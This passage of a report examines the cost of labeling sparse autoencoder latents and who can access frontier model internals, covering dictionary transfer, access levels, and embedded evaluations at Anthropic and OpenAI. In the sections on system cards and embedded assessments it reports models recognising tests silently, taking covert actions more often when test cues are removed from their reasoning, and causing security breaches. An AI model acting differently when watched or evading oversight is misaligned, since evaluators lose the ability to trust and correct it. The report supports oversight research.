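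The last two rows have the same number of latents and the same labeling cost, but training costs nearly 30 times as much when all the latents are in one layer. The cheaper version has a separate dictionary of about 5.6 million latents at three places in each of 60 layers. It would contain many duplicates across layers and would miss rarer concepts that the single wide dictionary might find.

The $200 million figure is a long extrapolation, and it is an upper estimate for the computation because only the encoder's first pass has to process every latent. Software that skips inactive latents everywhere else could cut the cost by up to a factor of six, to about $34 million, which would still be seven times the cost of explaining and fuzzing the latents.

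Gemma Scope, a real project with dictionaries of ordinary width, shows a similar pattern. It has more than 30 million latents, and Lieberum and colleagues used over 20% as much compute to make it as GPT-3's training required. At the same assumed GPU speed and price, that compute would cost about $250,000. Explaining and fuzzing 30 million latents would cost about $140,000. Part of the training compute went into versions with different sparsity, so a team that needed only one version would spend less on training.

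Training therefore costs more than explaining whenever a team writes one cheap explanation per latent. Adding fuzzing makes the two costs roughly comparable for dictionaries of a million latents or fewer. Explaining clearly costs more only when a team uses expensive agents. At Parkhamchuk and Payne's prices, explaining 30 million latents would cost between $12 million and $51 million, at least 47 times the cost of training them.

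### Starting again with each new model

Each label describes one latent in one dictionary for one model, and developers replace their models often. How much of the work a team has to repeat depends on how much the new model differs from the old one.

Much of a dictionary seems to remain usable after fine-tuning. McDougall and colleagues adapted their base-model dictionaries for the chat versions of Gemma 3 instead of training new ones, and cited earlier Google DeepMind work in which few latents needed replacing. *DLM-Scope* (2026) used base-model dictionaries unchanged on the instruction-tuned version of Dream-7B, a language model that fills in masked words rather than writing from left to right. The dictionaries worked nearly as well as ones trained on the tuned model at five of the six depths tested, but failed to transfer at the deepest layer.

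A narrow update may affect few latents. *SAE as a Crystal Ball* (2026) found that fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on mathematical reasoning mainly changed a small subset of the latents at the layer it examined.

A dictionary can also still work after its model is compressed, depending on the compression method. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) applied existing Gemma Scope dictionaries to pruned models, which have had some of their weights removed. On the full Gemma 3 1B, the dictionary left 1.1% of the variance in the activations unexplained. This rose to 2.4% when half the weights were removed with Wanda, a method that takes activations into account. Removing the smallest weights instead raised it to 7.7%, and the number of latents active per token fell from 11.4 to 4.5. An earlier study, *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025), also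 tried pruning the dictionaries as an alternative to training new ones on the pruned models.

A model trained from scratch is harder, because its activations use different directions. One possible solution is to translate the activations, which *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) explored as a way to transfer SAEs between models. *One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) trained a single SAE of 32,768 latents on activations from four models (Llama, Qwen3, SmolLM2 and Falcon3), after adapters had converted them into a shared format. The SAE left 13% to 15% of the variance unexplained. A fifth model, OLMo, then needed only its own adapter, and the SAE left 11% unexplained.

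With a shared dictionary, latent number 500 is the same latent in every model, so a team could in principle label it once. But this dictionary is small and was trained on only 400,000 activations, compared with billions for Gemma Scope. The paper also drew its example latents from a group selected for firing on similar texts in different models, so they don't show how well a typical label would transfer.

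These reconstruction results don't prove that the old labels remain correct. A dictionary can reconstruct the new activations well even if some latents now fire on different texts, and it may have no latent for something the model has just learned. Fuzzing every old label again would save little compared with relabeling the whole dictionary, since fuzzing accounts for about 92% of the cost of explaining and fuzzing a latent. It would be cheaper to run the same text through both versions of the model and relabel only the latents that fire differently. If 5% of 34 million latents had changed, new labels would cost about $7,800, compared with $156,000 for the whole dictionary.

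Retraining the dictionary from scratch would lose this advantage, because most latents in Shabalin and Piotrowski's widest transcoders had no close match in a second training run. A team that wants to keep its labels should continue training the old dictionary instead.

### The bill beside actual budgets

Google DeepMind says Gemma Scope took about 15% as much compute as training Gemma 2 9B, not counting the larger model used to help train it. If Gemma Scope's compute is worth $250,000 at rental prices, the training run was worth about $1.7 million. Explaining and fuzzing 30 million latents would then cost about 8% as much as the training run. Using agents would cost 7 to 31 times as much as the training run, based on the least and most expensive agent runs. None of these figures include salaries or failed experiments.

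For larger models, cheap labeling probably becomes a smaller share of the total. Training compute grows with both the parameters used per token and the amount of training text, and developers tend to increase the two together. The cost of labeling grows only with the number of latents. Labeling even a billion latents would cost $4.6 million, which is less than four training runs the size of GPT-3's, a 2020 model, on the same assumptions about GPU speed and price. But training a dictionary of a billion latents on a single layer might take as much compute as 160 such runs.

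Research groups outside the large developers have much smaller budgets. Transluce, a nonprofit, spent $21,125 describing the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B. At November 2026 prices, that would pay for explaining and fuzzing 4.6 million latents, or for 12,000 to 54,000 investigations by Parkhamchuk and Payne's agent. Explaining and fuzzing a billion latents would cost more than 200 times as much. Paulo and colleagues relied on a grant from the foundation Open Philanthropy and on computing from the cloud company CoreWeave.

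Cost can influence research before anyone labels a whole dictionary. Parkhamchuk and Payne considered giving their agent a general programming environment but chose a fixed set of tools, partly to save money.

Lieberum and colleagues see the cost of training dictionaries as the main limit on this research outside industry, and they released Gemma Scope to remove that limit. A group that uses a free dictionary of 131,072 latents would still pay about $600 to explain every latent and score the explanations by fuzzing.

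## Who can explain a frontier model

A research group can label a free dictionary for $600 only because someone else has already released both the dictionary and the model it describes. A group with millions of dollars still could not start on a closed frontier model, because the pipeline begins with activations and only the developer can record them.

### What each level of access allows

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels of access. With black-box access, an evaluator can send prompts and read the output, sometimes including the model's reasoning. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as token probabilities or a limited view of activations. White-box access lets the evaluator see all activations and gradients and fine-tune the model in any way.

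They designed these levels for tests of dangerous capabilities. Labeling needs a finer division, because token probabilities and activations are both grey-box but allow very different things:

| What an outsider has | What it allows | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | Using the model to explain or score the latents of other models | Every step that involves the model's own latents |
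| Token probabilities | Surprisal scoring and all-at-once simulation for other models, if the probabilities cover the prompt | The same |
| Activations, read-only | Training a dictionary, finding examples, writing explanations, and testing them by detection, fuzzing or simulation | Steering, gradients and methods that read the weights |
| Activations that the outsider can also change | Intervention scoring and agents that steer the model | Gradients, reading the weights, and training copies of the model |
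| Full weights | Every method so far, including natural language autoencoders | The training data and earlier snapshots |
| A dictionary and its explanations, without the model | Searching the labels and comparing latents' directions | Seeing which latents fire on a new text |

A developer could also offer something between the second and third rows. It could run its model and SAE over a corpus and share only the example texts for each latent, without any weights. At about 10 kB per latent, the file for a dictionary of 34 million latents would take up 340 GB. Outsiders could write and score explanations with any models they liked. They would have to trust that the file was genuine, although choosing the corpus themselves would make it harder for the developer to select flattering examples. Agents could not work from such a file because they need to run new texts through the model.

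### What developers have

Developers have the full weights and know what text the model learned from, so they can train and label a dictionary on similar text. They also keep earlier versions of the model, which allow them to rank latents by how much training changed each one.

Only the developer of a closed model can fine-tune a copy of it to explain its own latents. The developer can also use an unreleased model to write explanations and pay only for the computation. Labeling can run on GPUs that would otherwise be idle, because each explanation is a separate job that can wait until customer demand falls.

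Developers lack independence. Charnock and colleagues point out that outside evaluators have no clear conflict of interest, and that stable access would let them repeat a developer's tests instead of relying on the runs the developer chose to publish.

### What they have released and withheld

The large developers have released much more interpretability material for their open models than for their closed ones. OpenAI released explanations for the neurons of GPT-2 XL and dictionaries for GPT-2 small, along with code. For GPT-4, it published results and a sample of latents, but not the full dictionary of 16 million latents. Anthropic likewise published selected latents from Claude 3 Sonnet. Google DeepMind's two Gemma Scope releases cover its open Gemma models, and it has released nothing comparable for Gemini.

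Neuronpedia lists 40 models, all of them open-weight. The site includes methods from Anthropic that outsiders can use on open models, including natural language autoencoders and a tool for browsing attention heads. OpenAI's contributions include small models that it trained to have simple circuits.

System cards, the documents that developers publish about a new model's abilities and risks, now rely on evidence from inside closed models. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) gives an example from Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview. In 0.8% of cases, the model's output mentioned that it might be in a test. Anthropic also checked the activations, using probes (simple classifiers trained on activations) and a model that puts activations into words, and found the same idea, unstated in the output, in 6.5% of cases. An outsider who read every transcript could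 confirm only the 0.8% figure.

In both Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic also weakened the internal representations connected with being tested, and some kinds of misbehavior increased. To check this result, an outsider would have to know which directions Anthropic changed and whether the labels for those directions are accurate. Automated labels can mislead, as OpenAI's did for the latent tied to its model's assistant persona.

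Outsiders can do this kind of experiment when a developer lets them. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, worked with OpenAI and edited the written reasoning of OpenAI's o3 model. Removing passages that described the situation as a possible test raised the rate of covert actions from 13.2% to 24.2%, and inserting such passages lowered it from 24.5% to 18.6%. The experiment required more access than ordinary customers get, though not access to the model's activations.

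### What outsiders can use

Everyone else works on open-weight models, some of which now have more than a trillion parameters. Downloading a model that large is free, but running it takes a lot of hardware. Goodfire needed eight GPUs just to hold one copy of Kimi K2. Most groups therefore use smaller models or a shared service.

Neuronpedia's *Llama 3.3 70B, Temporal Feature Analysis, Featured Research, gpt-oss-20b*, an update from autumn 2025, added Llama 3.3 70B, then the service's biggest model, with a dictionary that Goodfire had trained. Users could send up to four prompts of 256 tokens in one request. That is enough to check a label, since an agent's 24 short test texts would fit into six requests. Collecting activations over 10 million tokens would take almost 10,000 requests, and Goodfire's 3 billion tokens would take 2.9 million.

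The same update included new labels for many Gemma Scope latents, written with a prompt designed for reasoning models such as Gemini 2.5 Flash. The dictionaries listed in the update have about 2 million latents, roughly 7% of the first Gemma Scope release. Some of these may have kept their old labels. Anyone can download the labels and example texts, so a group testing a new scorer does not have to collect its own.

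By 2026 Neuronpedia, the main public collection of labels for open models, held over five terabytes of activations, explanations and other data. Its funders include Open Philanthropy, the Long Term Future Fund and Anthropic, which develops closed models.

The National Deep Inference Fabric, based at Northeastern University, lets researchers write code that reads or changes a model's activations and runs it on a copy of the model that many users share. The US National Science Foundation announced $9 million for the project in 2024, and it has hosted models as large as Llama 3.1 405B. A small group can use the service to do most of what it could do with the weights, but only for models that the service hosts.

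Outsiders also benefit from finished dictionaries, such as Gemma Scope 2 and Alibaba's Qwen Scope. Individual researchers supply some of the missing ones. Neuronpedia credits David Chanin with dictionaries for Gemma 4, Qwen 3.5 and Olmo 3, and Andy Arditi with a set for gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. Donated computing also helps, such as CoreWeave's donation to Paulo and colleagues.

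Open weights don't include the training data. Ai2, a nonprofit institute, publishes the training data and code for its Olmo models along with the weights. Goodfire used the data and code to predict how a round of training would change a model's behavior, and then traced unwanted behavior to individual training examples. Researchers with only the weights can label a latent for an unwanted behavior, but they need the training data to find where the model learned it.

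### Goodfire and OpenAI

Goodfire's work is the clearest evidence that an outside company can do this at the scale of a frontier model. It recorded activations from Kimi K2 Thinking, trained an SAE on them, found interpretable latents and used them to steer the model's reasoning as the model generated it. Goodfire built the steering on the same modified server it had used to record the activations. It has published only a few of the latents, so the quality of the dictionary as a whole is unknown.

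Goodfire is also unusually well funded. It raised $150 million in February 2026 at a valuation of $1.25 billion, according to the company comparison *Goodfire vs OpenAI*. In November, The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reported that OpenAI had considered buying it for about four times that valuation. OpenAI's staff had spent the summer trying to understand how its AI had caused security breaches inside and outside the company. Chief executive Sam Altman spoke with Goodfire several times and was particularly interested in Nick Cammarata's work on neurons, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*.

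Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, relays a report that Goodfire turned OpenAI down because it thought it could be more valuable otherwise. The reported price is more than 1,000 times the $4.6 million that explaining and fuzzing a billion latents would cost. OpenAI already had the weights and the computers, so it was presumably willing to pay for people who know how to use them.

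The two companies agreed on a smaller arrangement. Goodfire will place interpretability researchers at OpenAI to analyze the internals of its models, mainly to help monitor and debug training. The work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. It gives outsiders access to a closed frontier model's activations, but it is closer to hiring a specialist than to an independent check.

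### Proposals for access to internals

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is the main official text on how much access evaluators should get. Companies that sign it promise outside evaluators "appropriate" access, which can mean best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. The code does not specify what each requires. Charnock and colleagues match these terms to their own levels of access, equating best practice with black-box access, the state of the art with grey-box and "more innovative" with white-box.

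Apollo Research argues for a stricter reading, in which state-of-the-art access should already include activations, fine-tuning and the unedited reasoning when the danger is that people could lose control of a model. It also argues that if a developer's own testers can steer the model, outside testers should be able to as well, unless the developer shows that outside testers don't need to. The code gives this argument some support, since its description of adequate access for in-house evaluators includes activations and gradients where appropriate.

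The two positions differ little on activations, because grey-box access can include a limited view of them. That might be enough for labeling, since a single dictionary would need activations from only one layer, and the evaluator would only need to read them, not change them. Parity would matter more for testing how a latent affects the output.

The code also considers at least 20 business days appropriate for most evaluations, but outside evaluators had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Charnock and colleagues note that some, including the UK's AI Security Institute, had less than a week with Sonnet 4.5. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the policy institute IAPS, lists the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation among the evaluators that lack the time and access for rigorous tests.

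A week would be just long enough to label one modest dictionary, given enough hardware. On a model that ran as fast as Kimi K2, with Goodfire's ten nodes and a dictionary of a million latents, the work would take roughly:

| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| Running the model over 16 billion tokens | 32 hours |
| Training the dictionary | 38 hours |
| Explaining and fuzzing a million latents | 43 hours |
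| Total | 4.7 days |

That leaves two days to use the labels and no time to fix mistakes. With 20 business days, a team could cover several layers or try a second dictionary if the first was poor. If the developer supplied a dictionary it had already trained, explaining and fuzzing would take less than two days.

### Why developers refuse

The most serious objection to sharing internals is that someone could steal the model. According to Charnock and colleagues, researchers have used token probabilities to work out details of a model's size and architecture. With access to activations and gradients, an attacker might recover some of its parameters, or even the weights.

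The usual proposal is for evaluators to work through an interface on the developer's servers, or on its premises, so that the weights never leave. Apollo Research's *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* also suggests software that runs an evaluator's program on the model's internals without letting anyone copy them. Some of this software isn't ready, because secure enclaves (protected areas of a computer) still need every party online at once, and cryptographic proofs are too slow for very large computations. Meanwhile, evaluators can already use computers in a guarded room.

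That reply is strong for labeling, because an evaluator needs to take away very little data. A million labels of 20 tokens each come to about 80 MB of plain text, while a trillion parameters take up at least 500 GB even in a compressed format. A developer could inspect the text before it left the building, and nobody could rebuild the model from it.

Trade secrets are harder to protect this way, because labels describe what the model has learned. A list of a million labels might reveal what data the developer bought or what tasks it trained the model to do. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes information about training and computing as commercially sensitive. Evaluators who work for several companies could also unintentionally pass ideas between them.

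Charnock and colleagues answer that other industries handle this with confidentiality agreements, accounts with limited access, and records of who opened which file. They also suggest redacting sensitive details that are not central to the results. These measures would let a few people see the evidence, but other readers still couldn't check it. A public dictionary for a closed model would therefore remain unlikely even if developers accepted all of these proposals.

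The third objection is misuse. A malicious evaluator with a version of the model that never refuses could use it to plan a cyberattack, and details of how the safeguards work would help others get around them. Labels could add to the danger by showing which latents make a model refuse, but only someone who can change the activations could exploit this, and ordinary customers can't. Read-only access for labeling is therefore much less risky than access for steering or fine-tuning. The safeguards proposed for steering and fine-tuning are screening staff, giving them accounts that expire, and recording what they do.

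All of this takes the developer's staff time. Charnock and colleagues propose common standards and a single contact person to reduce the burden. They also note that companies already volunteer for outside tests, and take this as a sign that the benefits may outweigh the drawbacks. This is weak evidence for white-box access, because a company might allow a week of prompting and still decide that sharing activations isn't worth it.

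### What evaluators get in practice

Access widened quickly in late 2026. In September, according to Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), frontier companies committed to giving outside evaluators access like an employee's to training, testing and deployment. One reason to work inside a company is that testing only the finished model catches some problems too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that a misaligned model could do harm inside the company long before release. Similarly, the labels in a feature dictionary for the released model are little help in explaining a version that only employees used.

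Anthropic went first in letting outside evaluators work from its offices. In October, six employees of the nonprofit METR began working there with company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic presents this as a way to be accountable without publishing everything.

In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators were free to state their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to rely on METR's judgment where a second opinion would be most useful. The assessment was about the speed of research, but claims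 about latents would raise the same problem because they also depend on interpretation.

OpenAI followed on November 16 with OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Depending on the task, assessors can get model checkpoints, source code and training data. The details are much narrower in some cases. Transluce, which described every neuron of Llama 3.1 8B in 2024, set out its terms in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*:

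- Its staff get six weeks from early December with a handful of models, at least one of them internal-only, and can read the models' unedited reasoning.
- OpenAI approves the staff, pays for computing and decides on requests for more access. Transluce takes no payment.
- OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce can't publish results about internal-only models.
- An oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board receives the complete report.

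The list does not include activations, so Transluce, which has the experience to label OpenAI's neurons, will review OpenAI's tests and transcripts instead. Transluce can ask for more and will publish which requests OpenAI declined. It expects a fuller assessment in early 2027 but says its current access is not comparable to an employee's.

Apollo Research has more time. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months to find out whether models try to subvert the company's control. The team is allowed to explain publicly how the limits on its access affected its conclusions. On December 4, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, and outside researchers warned that Apollo might be unable to reach a definite finding.

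Mowshowitz welcomes these agreements but considers them a retreat from Altman's September pledge of employee-level access. Judging by what has been announced, that criticism seems right. Of OpenAI's four assessors, only Goodfire has an announced role in analyzing model internals, and its first duty is to help OpenAI.

### How far findings on open models carry over

If outsiders can't study closed models, they can study open ones instead and hope that the results apply, as some do. After OpenAI found the toxic persona latent in GPT-4o, Arditi and Chen reproduced the finding in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. They trained dictionaries on seven layers of each model, and Neuronpedia hosts the latents with labels. Other companies built these two smaller models, so the result is good evidence that the phenomenon is not unique to OpenAI's model.

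It also shows a useful way to divide the work: a developer can report a finding about a closed model, and outsiders can look for the same thing in open models and test it as thoroughly as they like. If they didn't find it, the result would be harder to interpret, because a small open model might lack the ability in question.

Interpretability methods probably carry over from small models to frontier models better than measurements do. Goodfire's Kimi K2 run used the same kind of SAE that researchers train on models a hundredth of the size, and it still found latents that could steer the model. But explanation scores change with model size, as OpenAI found with its early neuron explanations. An estimate of label quality from an 8-billion-parameter model would probably be too high for a frontier model, though nobody outside the lab that built it can measure by how much.

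Individual labels can't be transferred to a model without access to its activations, because training an adapter between two models requires activations from both. Even the most promising way to reuse labels therefore requires the same access as the rest of the pipeline.

A developer could best test how well open results transfer by running a public pipeline, with public settings and text, on one layer of a closed model and publishing only the average scores. At November 2026 prices, explaining and fuzzing 500 latents would cost about $2.30. A developer that already had a dictionary could run the test in an afternoon, and the average scores would reveal almost nothing about how it had trained the model.
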